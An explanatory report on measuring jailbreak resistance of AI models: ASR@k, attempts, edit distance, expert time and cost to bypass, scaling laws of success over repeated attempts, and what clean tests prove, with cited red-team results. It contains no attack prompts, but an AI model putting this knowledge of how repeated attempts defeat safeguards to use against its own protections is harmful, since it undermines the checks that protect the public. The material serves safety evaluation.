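# Measuring Jailbreak Resistance: Attempts, Edit Distance, Time and Cost to Bypass

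## What attack-effort metrics measure

Attack-effort metrics measure how much work it takes to defeat an AI model's protections. The companies behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini train their models to refuse certain requests, such as help with building a weapon or breaking into a computer network. Many also run separate filters that screen users' messages and the model's replies. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that it had found a way past the protections of every system it had tested. Because a yes-or-no test therefore distinguishes few models, testers now measure how many attempts, how much rewording, how many hours of skilled work, and how much computing or money a bypass takes.

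### From request to verdict

A *safeguard* is any measure meant to stop a model from giving harmful help: refusals learned in training, a filter on inputs or outputs, or a combination of these. A *request* is one harmful goal in the test set. A *jailbreak*, or bypass, is an input that gets a harmful request past the safeguard. An *attempt* is one input to the system and the one response to it. A *judge*, which may be a person, a written rule or another model, decides whether that response counts as a bypass.

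*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a security ranking from the non-profit FAR.AI, began with 360 requests spread evenly over five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Each attempt wrapped one request in a jailbreak that combined known techniques and sent it to the model as an ordinary user message, sometimes with a scripted follow-up. Three automated scorers then rated, from 0 to 1, how fully the response complied, whether it addressed the actual request, and how much of a prepared checklist of harmful content it contained. To count as a success, a response had to clear all three thresholds: 0.75 for compliance, 0.75 for relevance and 0.5 for the checklist. This rules out helpful answers to a different question and vague answers to the right one. On 600 responses that people had also labelled, the scorers agreed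 with the human labels 89 percent of the time, and most of the disagreements were real jailbreaks that the scorers had missed.

### The attack success rate

The *attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of requests for which the judge finds that the attack succeeded. The name is a little misleading because, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), it suggests a fraction of attacks, whereas published rates on jailbreaks give the fraction of goals that the attacker reached, however many attacks that took. The formula in the OECD's catalogue of AI metrics instead divides successful attacks by total attempts, which can give a very different number for the same test.

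Counting successful requests doesn't show how much effort each one took. A request that gets through on the first try and one that gets through on the five-hundredth each count as one success, so an ASR of 60 percent alone could describe a safeguard that fails immediately or one that fails only after days of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* shows how much the rate can vary with the number of attempts for prompt injection, a related attack that hides instructions in what a model reads. A single strong attack got past Opus 4.5's safeguards 4.7 percent of the time, but the rate rose to 33.6 percent with ten attempts and 63 percent with a hundred. Any of these three figures could be reported as the model's attack success rate.

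The remedy is to state the number of attempts. *Bypass-after-k* is a descriptive name for the share of requests on which at least one of k attempts succeeds; papers mostly write it ASR@k. Let J(i,t) equal 1 if the judge accepts the response to attempt t on request i as a bypass, and 0 if not. For n requests,

ASR@k = (1/n) × Σᵢ max[J(i,1), …, J(i,k)].

The maximum reaches 1 at the first success, so a tester who needs only this figure can then move on to the next request. When a paper omits the suffix, readers have to check what "ASR" means there. In *SEMA-Auto* (2026), a paper on attacks that unfold over a conversation, plain "ASR" usually means one attempt per request. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) uses it for success on any of up to K responses. Papers also need to define k, because a variant of the metric in *SEMA-Auto* counts every turn of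 a conversation as an attempt.

### Units of effort

Attempts are the inputs an attacker sends, up to and including the first that succeeds. The size of the input change is the distance between a blocked input and a successful one. It is usually measured as *edit distance to bypass*, the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the blocked input into the successful one while keeping the harmful meaning. Computation is the processing an attack uses, including any helper models that draft or score inputs. Expert hours are the working time skilled people need to find a jailbreak. Money is what the whole search costs in model fees, rented computing and, where the tester counts them, wages.

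UK AISI has measured attack effort in time. For two models released six months apart, its experts needed ten minutes to find a broadly effective jailbreak for one and more than seven hours for the other. Timm and colleagues measured effort in dollars, and put the cost of finding such a jailbreak by random search at about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

These units do not convert into one another at a fixed rate. Nguyen and colleagues warn that equal numbers of responses need not mean equal computation. One of the attacks they ran goes through 250 rounds of search, with 512 candidates in each, before it submits a single input for judging. Another sends the request in four translations and keeps the best result. The translation attack therefore counts as more attempts, even though the search takes more computation.

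A hypothetical test of a library's chatbot shows how the units compare. The chatbot has a filter that should stop it from revealing the endings of ten novels, and the test set has ten requests, one per novel. A tester uses a second model to draft twenty wordings of the question, and a program sends all twenty in the same order for every novel, for a total of 200 attempts. A librarian judges the replies and marks each one that reveals the ending.

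| Novel | First attempt to get through | Successes in 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 20 |
| B | 1 | 11 |
| C | 2 | 6 |
| D | 4 | 4 |
| E | 7 | 2 |
| F | 12 | 1 |
| G | 19 | 1 |
| H, I and J | none | 0 |

ASR@1 is 20 percent, ASR@5 is 40 percent and ASR@20 is 70 percent. The OECD's formula gives 22.5 percent (45 successes in 200 attempts). On novel C, the filter blocked the first wording but let through the second, which differs by three characters, so the edit distance to bypass is at most three (a smaller change might also have worked). The computation was 240 model calls, 200 to the chatbot and 40 to the model that drafted the wordings. The tester worked for two hours. At 5 cents a call and $30 an hour, the total cost is $72, or a little over $10 for each of the seven endings obtained.

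### Any, all, and how soon

We can use the same 200 attempts to measure three things that people often confuse. One is ASR@k, which measures whether any of k attempts succeeds. It is appropriate when the attacker needs an answer only once and can recognise a good one.

A metric that requires *all* k attempts to succeed measures reliability. It replaces the maximum in the formula above with a minimum. Only novel A in the library meets this requirement, so the figure drops from 70 percent to 10 percent. The standard notation comes from ordinary performance tests. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of AI agents in customer service, introduced pass^k for the chance that all k trials of a task succeed. The older pass@k is the chance that at least one does. With c successes in n trials of a task, the estimate for pass^k is C(c,k)/C(n,k), the share of possible groups of k trials in which every trial succeeds.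 The estimate for pass@k is 1 − C(n−c,k)/C(n,k). Novel B has 11 successes in 20 attempts, which form 190 possible pairs. Both attempts succeed in 55 of the pairs (29 percent), and at least one succeeds in 154 (81 percent).

Real systems can complete far more tasks at least once than they complete every time. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) presents a benchmark of 507 business tasks with no attacker involved. Given twenty tries at each task, the model Kimi-K3 completed 93.89 percent of the tasks at least once and 17.60 percent every time.

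Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) apply the idea to jailbreaks in *The Great Pretender*. They object that the usual test scores a prompt that works once in ten tries the same as one that works all ten times. When they required ten harmful verdicts out of ten instead of one, success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points. But the drop came from the judge, a model whose verdicts on the same response can vary. With the judge's randomness switched off, the stricter requirement did not change the rates. So "all of k" can refer to repeated responses or to repeated verdicts on one response, and only repeated responses test the safeguard.

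Another metric is the number of attempts before the first success. The average is 6.6 for the seven novels whose endings leaked, but this excludes novels H, I and J, on which the filter did best. Each of those three is a *censored result*, meaning that the test ended before any bypass, so the effort needed is known only to exceed the *attack budget*, here twenty attempts. A median can include all ten novels, and it falls between 7 and 12 attempts.

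The average number of rounds to a first jailbreak can mislead when it is reported without the success rate, because it leaves out conversations in which the attack failed. In *ADVERSA* (2026), a study of safeguards over long conversations, the average was 1.25 rounds, but only four of the fifteen conversations produced a jailbreak, three in the first round and one in the second. A count of first successes at each step is more informative. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) gives this count for an automated attack that refines its input step by step. Of the attack's 477 successes against Claude Fable 5, 247 came at the first step. Later steps added fewer and fewer, at least for this attack.

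### One request or most of them

In ASR@20, a novel counts as a success if any of the twenty wordings works on it, so the seven successes may have needed several different wordings. If the best single wording worked on four novels, an attacker who knew only that wording would get four endings rather than seven.

A *universal jailbreak* is one reusable technique that works on most harmful requests in a domain, so an attacker who has one doesn't need to start again for each question. Testers define "most" differently. Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI set the threshold at more than 75 percent of the requests in at least one field. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for a single prompt that cleared all ten of its biology and chemistry questions, and $10,000 to the first team to clear them with several prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) required success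 on all five of its questions. A technique that worked on 80 percent of the requests in a field would therefore be universal by FAR.AI's definition but would not qualify for the top prize in either OpenAI program.

The distinction between narrow and universal jailbreaks became a public dispute in June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic, the developer of Claude, to cut off foreign nationals' access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic shut them down for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company said it understood the cause to be a narrow jailbreak that had turned up a few minor, already known software flaws, and that thousands of hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak. It argued that a narrow finding should not force a product recall. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is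 Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, agree that universal jailbreaks are of particular concern but hold that narrow ones in high-risk fields are still dangerous.

A jailbreak's breadth and its harm are separate quantities, and the draft severity scale that Anthropic published after restoring Fable 5 treats them that way. The scale covers breadth, the capability an attacker gains, how easily the jailbreak can be turned into a working attack, and how easily it can be discovered. Assessors can raise the rating of a narrow technique if a single output is serious enough.

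### The threat model

All these figures depend on a *threat model*, the stated assumptions about what the attacker wants, knows, can access and can spend. Chouldechova and colleagues divide it into a criterion for success, the range of harmful requests that the test set samples, and the conditions under which the attacker works. In the library example, someone has to decide whether a broad hint counts as giving away the ending, and whether ten famous novels can represent the whole catalogue. If the library locks an account after three questions about a book, the relevant figure for an attacker with one account is ASR@3, which is 30 percent, and the 70 percent figure does not apply. UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* therefore says that developers should write down what the safeguard must prevent, which attackers it must stop and what assumptions they are making before they gather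 evidence.

A model that resists every attempt in one setting can fail often in another. VentureBeat reported in early 2026 that a prompt injection attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning and no added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6 percent by the 200th attempt.

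Attack-effort metrics also depend on which attacker is assumed. According to *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026), a single ASR reflects the most an attacker can achieve with one selected version of an attack, but a defender has to care about every request that some version can reach. In the library example, the best wording works for 40 percent of requests, while at least one of the twenty wordings works for 70 percent. A librarian who blocked only the best wording would leave the others in use. The dollar figures from Timm and colleagues also assume a particular attacker, since they left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies. Their $58 is the cost for an attacker who combines known techniques at random and learns nothing from earlier attempts.

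## How the chance of a bypass grows with repeated attempts

A chatbot picks its words partly at random, so a request that meets a refusal on one attempt can get an answer on the next. For a single request, let p be the *per-attempt success probability*, the chance that any one attempt succeeds. Each attempt then fails with probability 1 − p. If p stays the same and no attempt influences another, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

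1 − (1 − p)^k.

For p = 0.01, the chance of at least one bypass is 1 percent after one attempt, about 60 percent after 90 and about 98 percent after 392. Nguyen and colleagues work through almost the same case and point out that p stays the same throughout. The chance of a bypass rises because the attacker has made more attempts, not because the safeguard has weakened.

When the chance p that an attempt succeeds is small, the number of attempts needed for a given overall chance of success is roughly inversely proportional to p. An attacker needs 69 attempts for an even chance of at least one success at p = 0.01, and 693 at p = 0.001. If a developer makes each attempt ten times less likely to succeed, the attacker therefore needs about ten times as many. The extra attempts are a large obstacle for someone typing by hand but a smaller one for a program.

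### Why the average does not settle the curve

ASR@k is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^k over all the requests in the test set, and p varies from one request to another. Test sets can share an average p of 1 percent, and so the same ASR@1, and still behave very differently as attempts mount up:

| How p varies across the requests | ASR@1 | ASR@10 | ASR@100 | ASR@1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every request has p = 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
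| Half have p = 2%, half have p = 0 | 1% | 9% | 43% | 50% |
| One in a hundred always gets through, the rest never do | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Repeated attempts raise the chance of a bypass only for requests that are neither certain to get through nor impossible. Putting the average p into the single-request formula overstates ASR@k whenever requests differ in p. Once a request has got through, further successes on it add nothing, so a high p on one request can't make up for a low p on another. In the library example, 22.5 percent of the 200 attempts succeeded. If every novel had had that chance, twenty attempts on each should have revealed about 99 percent of the endings, but they revealed 70 percent.

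Monteuuis and colleagues write the metric that requires all k attempts to succeed as the average of p^k. For large k, this metric depends on the requests with p near 1, while ASR@k depends on those with p near 0, about which a short test gives the least information.

### Estimating the curve from recorded attempts

Suppose a tester has made n attempts on a request, without stopping at the first success, and c of them succeeded. The pass@k estimate from ordinary performance tests then gives the chance of at least one success in k attempts straight from the record:

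1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k).

The fraction is the share of groups of k attempts that contain only failures, and it is zero if there are fewer than k failures. For the library chatbot, averaging the combinatorial estimate over the ten novels gives an ASR@5 of 45 percent. The first five attempts revealed 40 percent of the endings, but that figure depends on the order in which the program happened to send the wordings, while the estimate averages over every order.

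This estimator requires no assumption about how p varies, but k cannot exceed n, because you can't pick a group of 1,000 from 100 recorded attempts. The estimate for each request also becomes coarse well before k reaches n. At k = n, it can only be 0 or 1 because there is only one group to pick.

A tester who wants ASR@1,000 from 100 attempts per request has to extrapolate. The simplest way is to take the observed fraction c/n as p for each request, put it into 1 − (1 − p)^k and average the results. This tends to underestimate the success rate, mostly because of the requests with no successes. A request with p = 0.002 has an 82 percent chance of no successes in 100 attempts. The method then sets p to zero and so predicts that the request will never get through, although its real chance over 1,000 attempts is 86 percent.

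### A model of how requests differ

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem with a method called SABER, which estimates how p is distributed across the whole set of requests instead of estimating it for each one. A best-of-N attack makes N attempts and keeps any that works, so N is the k in the formulas above.

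They assume that the values of p follow a Beta distribution. This is a family of curves between 0 and 1, with a density proportional to p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1). The average of p is α/(α+β). When α is below 1, the curve piles up near zero, which describes a test set with many requests that the attack almost never gets through and fewer that it gets through often. Averaging the chance of N straight failures over this distribution gives an exact result:

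1 − ASR@N = Γ(α+β) Γ(β+N) / [Γ(β) Γ(α+β+N)].

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole. For large N the expression simplifies to

ASR@N ≈ 1 − [Γ(α+β)/Γ(β)] × N^(−α).

The exponent α sets the pace. Each tenfold increase in attempts multiplies the share of requests that still hold by 10^(−α), so a larger α means faster growth. (One sentence in the paper has this the wrong way round, but the formula leaves no doubt.)

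With α = 0.4 and β = 4, the average p is 0.4/4.4, so ASR@1 is about 9 percent. Γ(4.4)/Γ(4) is about 1.69 and 100^(−0.4) is about 0.158, so ASR@100 is about 1 − 1.69 × 0.158, or 73 percent (the exact expression gives 74). At 1,000 attempts the rate is 89 percent. If every request had the average p of 9 percent, ASR@100 would be above 99.9 percent, so most of the resistance in this test set comes from requests whose p is well below the average.

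The simplified law fails for very small N. In this example, it gives a negative success rate at N = 1. Feng and colleagues correct this by replacing N with N + β + (α−1)/2, which brings the success rate at one attempt back to 9 percent.

To find α and β, a tester makes n attempts on each request and counts the successes. For any α and β, the model gives the probability of seeing c successes on a request:

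C(n, c) × B(c+α, n−c+β) / B(α, β),

where B(a, b) = Γ(a)Γ(b)/Γ(a+b). The tester multiplies these probabilities over all the requests and has a computer search for the α and β that make the product largest. This is a fit by maximum likelihood. A request with no successes in 100 attempts counts here as evidence that its p is probably low, and the fit doesn't have to treat it as zero.

Adding requests improves the fit more than adding attempts per request. In simulations with 159 requests, Feng and colleagues found that 50 attempts per request gave nearly the same spread of estimates as 1,000. With a fixed total of 10,000 attempts, their estimate of α varied least with about ten attempts on each of 1,000 requests.

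Their preferred forecast also uses the rate measured at n attempts. This *anchored* estimator is

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α.

The extrapolation starts from the observed curve and uses the fitted model only for the slope beyond that point, so β is not needed. In the example, 26.4 percent of requests have not produced a bypass after 100 attempts. Increasing the attempts tenfold multiplies that share by 0.1^0.4, or 0.398, which leaves 10.5 percent at 1,000 attempts and gives an ASR@1,000 of 89.5 percent.

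Turning the formula round gives the number of attempts needed to reach a target rate τ:

N ≈ n × [(1 − ASR@n)/(1 − τ)]^(1/α).

In the example, reaching an ASR of 95 percent would take about 6,400 attempts. This estimate is much more sensitive to α than the forecast ASR is. If the data only narrowed α to between 0.3 and 0.5, the forecast for ASR@1,000 would range from 87 to 92 percent, which is tolerable, but the number of attempts needed to reach 95 percent would range from about 2,800 to over 25,000. Reporting an interval is therefore even more important for a safeguard's "attempts to reach 95 percent" than for its ASR.

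### How well the forecasts did

Feng and colleagues tested the method on 159 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. They used three attacks: random changes to the text, a model trained to add text to the request, and a model that rewrites the request. They ran each attack against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-4.1-mini and scored the replies with two automated judges, giving twelve combinations. For each combination, they made 10,000 attempts per request to establish the true ASR@1,000, then tried to predict it from 100 of those attempts drawn at random.

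The anchored forecasts were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the naive ones. For the random text changes against GPT-4.1-mini, with one of the judges, the true rate was 92.6 percent, while the anchored forecast was 89.4 percent and the naive one 77.2 percent. In a separate comparison, cutting the number of requests from 159 to 80 raised the method's average error only from 1.7 to 2.1 points.

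The average error makes both methods look slightly more accurate than they are, because in some combinations nearly every request had got through by 1,000 attempts, leaving little to predict. The largest anchored error was about six points. Nine of the twelve forecasts were too low, which is the worse direction for a developer deciding whether a safeguard is good enough. Feng and colleagues tested less thoroughly whether they could predict the number of attempts needed to reach a given success rate. From 200 attempts per request, they predicted that 95 percent of requests would get through after 466, 382 and 197 attempts in three cases, and the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223. None of these is far beyond the 200 attempts already made, so they are little evidence of how well the method predicts targets thousands of attempts away.

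The same experiments show why ASR@1 can rank attacks in the wrong order. Against GPT-4.1-mini, the model trained to add text did better than random text changes on the first attempt, but the random changes had overtaken it by the fifteenth. By 1,000 attempts, the random changes had succeeded on 93 percent of requests and the trained model on 75 percent. This is consistent with the formula, which implies that the attack with the larger α catches up. The fitted α was 0.37 for the random changes and 0.16 for the trained model.

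The Beta curve is convenient but doesn't always fit. It passed a statistical check in nine of the twelve combinations, was borderline in one and failed in two, where too many requests had p close to 0 or 1. It also implies that every request eventually gets through, because it gives no weight to p = 0 exactly. A filter that always blocks a certain word would break that assumption. Feng and colleagues suggest adding a share π of requests that never get through, so that ASR@N levels off at 1 − π. No finite test can distinguish such a request from one with a very small p, so setting the ceiling partly depends on a judgment about how the safeguard works.

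A cruder method skips the distribution and extends a straight line through the measured curve for small k, plotted on logarithmic axes. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, explain why this goes wrong. The points on the curve all come from the same attempts, so they are not independent measurements, and some are much noisier than others. The curve's slope may also change as k grows. On records with 10,000 attempts per problem, drawn from mathematics, programming and jailbreak tests, straight-line forecasts were often poor and sometimes exceeded 100 percent. A fit like Feng and colleagues' came closest to the true curve.

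Kazdan and colleagues also have the tester direct each new attempt at the request with the fewest successes so far, because at large k it makes almost no difference whether an easy request has p = 0.25 or p = 0.75. Simulations supported this approach most clearly for test sets with many easy requests and a few very hard ones.

### Power laws and exponentials

Under the Beta law, the chance that every attempt on a single request has failed falls exponentially, shrinking by the same factor with each attempt. Over the whole test set, the share of requests not yet bypassed falls far more slowly, as a power of the number of attempts, N. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) reports both patterns in a record of repeated jailbreak attempts on 159 HarmBench requests. Each request followed the exponential, while the average across requests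 followed a power law for Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini models.

The power law comes from the requests with very small p. After k attempts, a request with p well above 1/k has almost certainly succeeded, and one with p well below 1/k has almost certainly failed every time. So the requests that have not yet succeeded are roughly those with p below 1/k. If the density of requests near p = 0 behaves like p^(b−1), the share below 1/k is proportional to k^(−b), which is a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues prove this and, under some mild conditions, its converse, that a power law with exponent b appears only if the density near zero has that shape. In the Beta model, b is α.

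Llama 3 8B was the exception. Its curve rose faster than any power law, which Schaeffer and colleagues attribute to every request getting through within the attempts allowed. No large group of nearly impossible requests slowed the rise in the average. They also suspect that power laws arise partly because designers deliberately build test sets with requests ranging from easy to hard. An exponent fitted on one set of requests therefore may not hold for another, even with the same model and attack.

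Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, put both kinds of growth into one formula. Let p_min be the lower limit of p over all the requests, and let μ = −ln(1 − p_min). If the density of requests thins out as a power near that limit, then for large k

share still holding ≈ C × k^(−ν) × e^(−μk),

where C is a constant and ν depends on how many requests lie close to the limit. If some requests have p as close to zero as one likes, μ is zero and only the power of k remains. This is the polynomial regime. If even the hardest request has some minimum chance of getting through, the exponential factor eventually takes over. With p_min = 0.001, that factor is 0.90 at 100 attempts, 0.37 at 1,000 and less than 0.0001 at 10,000, so a tester who stopped at 100 could easily miss it.

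In experiments on Llama and OLMo models, Halder and colleagues found that the chance of a bypass grew polynomially with the number of replies sampled to plain harmful requests. When they added text designed to weaken the refusal, the growth gained an exponential component. Under attack, the curve stayed close to polynomial for a stronger model, which they label GPT-Turbo-4.5, but not for the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They interpret these results to mean that a strong enough attack leaves no request with a near-zero chance of a bypass.

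Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes both regimes. A test set is finite, so it always has a hardest request. Once there are enough attempts for even that request to succeed, it alone determines the end of the curve, which must then be exponential. To check this, Biroli made 10,000 varied attempts on each of 400 requests against two Qwen models, then recalculated the curve for random subsets of the requests. The larger the subset, the later the exponential part began. Its start also depended on the judge. For one model, it began at around 100 attempts under a lenient judge but had not begun by 10,000 under a stricter one. If Biroli is right, an exponential ending mainly shows that the test set has run out of hard requests, and it doesn't imply that requests outside the test set will soon succeed.

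Biroli also found no stable power law before that point. The exponent rose steadily, from about 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 at several hundred. Biroli models p with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of p follows a bell-shaped curve. This puts fewer requests at extremely small p than a Beta distribution does, so growth keeps speeding up. When fitted on up to 100 attempts and extended to 10,000, the log-normal model was typically off by a factor of about 1.2 in the share of requests not yet bypassed. The Beta model was off by a factor of 1.7 on one system and almost 2 on the other. If the exponent keeps rising, a forecast that fixes it early will be too low, as most of Feng and colleagues' forecasts were.

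The evidence for the shape of the curve is good, but the evidence for what causes it is weaker. Biroli tested small open models, mostly by adding random noise to a model's internal representation of the request, and says the theory does not cover attacks that improve their input step by step. Biroli's work therefore does not show whether the strong attacks in Halder and colleagues' experiments remove the nearly impossible requests. A human check also found that most of the replies the lenient judge had flagged were harmless, although the log-normal forecasts held up under stricter judging. The choice between the Beta and log-normal models makes little difference when forecasting from 100 attempts to a few hundred, but it starts to matter for forecasts into the thousands.

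### Forecasting the most effective input

So far p has belonged to a request. It can also belong to one exact wording of a request, and then the interesting quantity is how high p gets for the best wording an attacker comes across. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate this from wordings that have mostly failed. When wording i has success probability pᵢ and the attacker tries each wording once, the chance of at least one success is

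1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_n),

which reduces to the formula for a single request when all the probabilities are equal.

Their forecast uses the success probabilities of the ten best wordings in a test. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that if p is the probability that a wording works, −log(−log p) for the top wordings should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of wordings tried. −log p for the best wording therefore shrinks by the same factor each time the number of wordings goes up tenfold. Suppose the best of 100 wordings works 0.1 percent of the time and the best of 1,000 works 1 percent of the time. Then −log p has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase, the best of 10,000 will work about 5 percent of the time and the best of 100,000 about 13 percent.

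Jones and colleagues tried this on requests about dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they forecast from 900 wordings to 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true highest probability 86 percent of the time. Most of these tests measured the probability of one harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other ways of giving the same answer. In a smaller test that sampled full replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku, they correctly predicted in 75 percent of cases whether the best wording would work more than half the time. A forecast built on ten data points depends a good deal on which wordings were in the test, and it holds only if later attackers draw theirs from the same source.

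### When attempts are not independent

All these forecasts assume that attempts on a request are independent, with a fixed chance of success. Real tests can depart from this in several ways, most plainly through repetition. If the attack always produces the same input and the model always gives the same reply to it, a hundred attempts are no more likely to succeed than one. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports a set of results with this fault. Every stored reply was genuine, so nothing looked wrong, but the formula no longer described an attacker's search. Attempts can differ only if the attack varies its input, or if the model or its safeguard behaves randomly.

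Biroli proves that sampling many replies to one wording never gives a better chance of a bypass than trying the same number of fresh wordings, and that the gap grows the more the wordings differ in how often they succeed. Suppose half the possible wordings of a request succeed 2 percent of the time and the other half never do. A hundred attempts with a fresh wording each time have a 63 percent chance of at least one success. A hundred attempts with one randomly chosen wording have a 43 percent chance, because half the time the attacker has picked a wording that can't work. Anyone reporting ASR@100 should therefore state whether the attempts were a hundred wordings, a hundred replies to one wording or some mixture.

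Attackers who learn cause trouble in the opposite direction. Kazdan and colleagues exclude them from their method, along with any other procedure in which one attempt depends on the result of the last. A more general formula still applies. If h₁ is the chance that the first attempt succeeds, h₂ the chance that the second succeeds given that the first failed, and so on, the chance of success within k attempts is

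1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − h_k).

If attempts on one request are independent, h, the chance that an attempt succeeds after all earlier ones have failed, always equals the single-attempt success rate p. If h instead starts at 1 percent and rises by 0.1 percentage points after each failure, the attacker has an 83 percent chance of success within 50 attempts, compared with about 40 percent if h stays at 1 percent. A forecast fitted to the first few attempts would miss most of that difference. A service that suspends accounts after repeated refusals lowers h to zero.

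Results for a whole test set can hide which of these is happening. New successes usually become rarer as a test goes on, even when p never changes for any request, because the easy requests get through first. In the example with α = 0.4 and β = 4, the average chance on the next attempt is 9 percent at the start and 0.4 percent for requests that have not been bypassed after 100 attempts. One automated attack got more than half of its successes against Claude Fable 5 at the first step, either because its later attempts were weaker or because the remaining requests were harder. A tester can check by continuing after the first success and comparing early and late attempts on the same request. If the late ones succeed about as often, a fixed p is a reasonable assumption.

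## What a test without a bypass proves

If no attempt succeeds, the tester has no observed success rate to extrapolate. When a filter blocks all 300 attempts, the chance of success per attempt could still be 0.1 percent, since at that rate all 300 would fail 74 percent of the time. A test without a bypass is evidence against success rates high enough to make that result unlikely, but it doesn't prove that a bypass is impossible.

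### The rule of three

For independent attempts with a fixed success probability p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians find the p at which this chance falls to 5 percent and treat it as a 95 percent upper bound:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 is −ln 0.05 (2.996) rounded up. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this *rule of three* to surgeons, some of whom were reporting keyhole operations with no serious complications. Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published series in which no patient had lost a limb or died from a damaged blood vessel. The upper bounds ranged from 0.4% to 12% of operations. The smaller series had higher bounds because they had less data, not because the surgery was more dangerous.

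Under the exact formula, a tester needs 299 attempts without a bypass to get an upper bound of 1 percent, and 2,995 to get 0.1 percent. The rule of three gives a bound that is slightly too high when n is small. For example, *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which sets out a protocol for AI evaluation, reports an upper bound of 13.9 percent for zero false positives among 20 components, while the rule of three gives 15 percent.

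If n counts attempts on one request, as with 299 attempts on the same request, the bound applies to that request's p. If n counts requests drawn at random from a larger collection, with one attempt on each, the bound applies to the average p in that collection, which is ASR@1. A collection with a low ASR@1 can have a much higher ASR@100. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 once each, with no jailbreak added, and their strictest judge for these requests found no successes. That puts the upper bound on ASR@1 at 5.8 percent. When they sent each request 100 times, the same judge found at least one success for half of the requests. Some of these successes may be the judge's mistakes, since it had 100 responses per request to misjudge, but the two results are compatible even if none are.

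An upper bound is also a poor substitute for an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using 95 percent bounds for caution can backfire in later calculations. Suppose 100 attempts at each of ten requests all fail. The upper bound on the success rate per attempt is about 3 percent for each request, and at that rate all ten would almost certainly succeed within 1,000 attempts. The data don't support that forecast, and fitting the Beta model avoids it.

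### How far a clean result should move belief

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how much a clean test should change someone's mind about a system. The calculation compares two hypotheses. If the system is unsafe, a prompt from the test set produces a harmful response with probability p_u, and if the system is acceptable, with a lower probability p_s. The *likelihood ratio* is the chance of a clean result under the first hypothesis divided by its chance under the second:

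Λ = [(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)]^n.

The new odds that the system is unsafe are the prior odds multiplied by the ratio Λ. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio of 0.1 divides them by ten.

Kaur's main example uses 520 prompts, the size of the public test set AdvBench, and compares an unsafe system with a harm rate of 0.001 to an acceptable one with a rate of 0.0005. The unsafe system passes the whole test 59 percent of the time and the acceptable one 77 percent, so the ratio of the two is 0.77. Passing is therefore almost no evidence that a system is acceptable, since someone who started at a 50 percent chance that it was unsafe would only drop to 44 percent after 520 clean results.

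The ratio is close to 1 partly because the two hypothesized rates are close together. If the unsafe rate were 0.01 and the acceptable rate still 0.0005, the same clean test would give a ratio of about 0.007, which is strong evidence for the acceptable rate. So 520 prompts without a bypass can largely rule out a common failure but can hardly distinguish a rare failure from one twice as common.

Kaur calculates how many clean prompts a tester needs when the acceptable system has half the harm rate of the unsafe one:

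| Reduction in the odds that the system is unsafe | Unsafe rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By a factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| By a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| By a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

How much a clean result must reduce the odds that a system is unsafe depends on the stakes. If releasing an unsafe system would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the odds start out even, a clean result has to cut them by a factor of 100 to justify release. The largest of the eight test sets that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts, which is enough to meet this standard at a harm rate of 1 percent but far too few at 0.1 percent.

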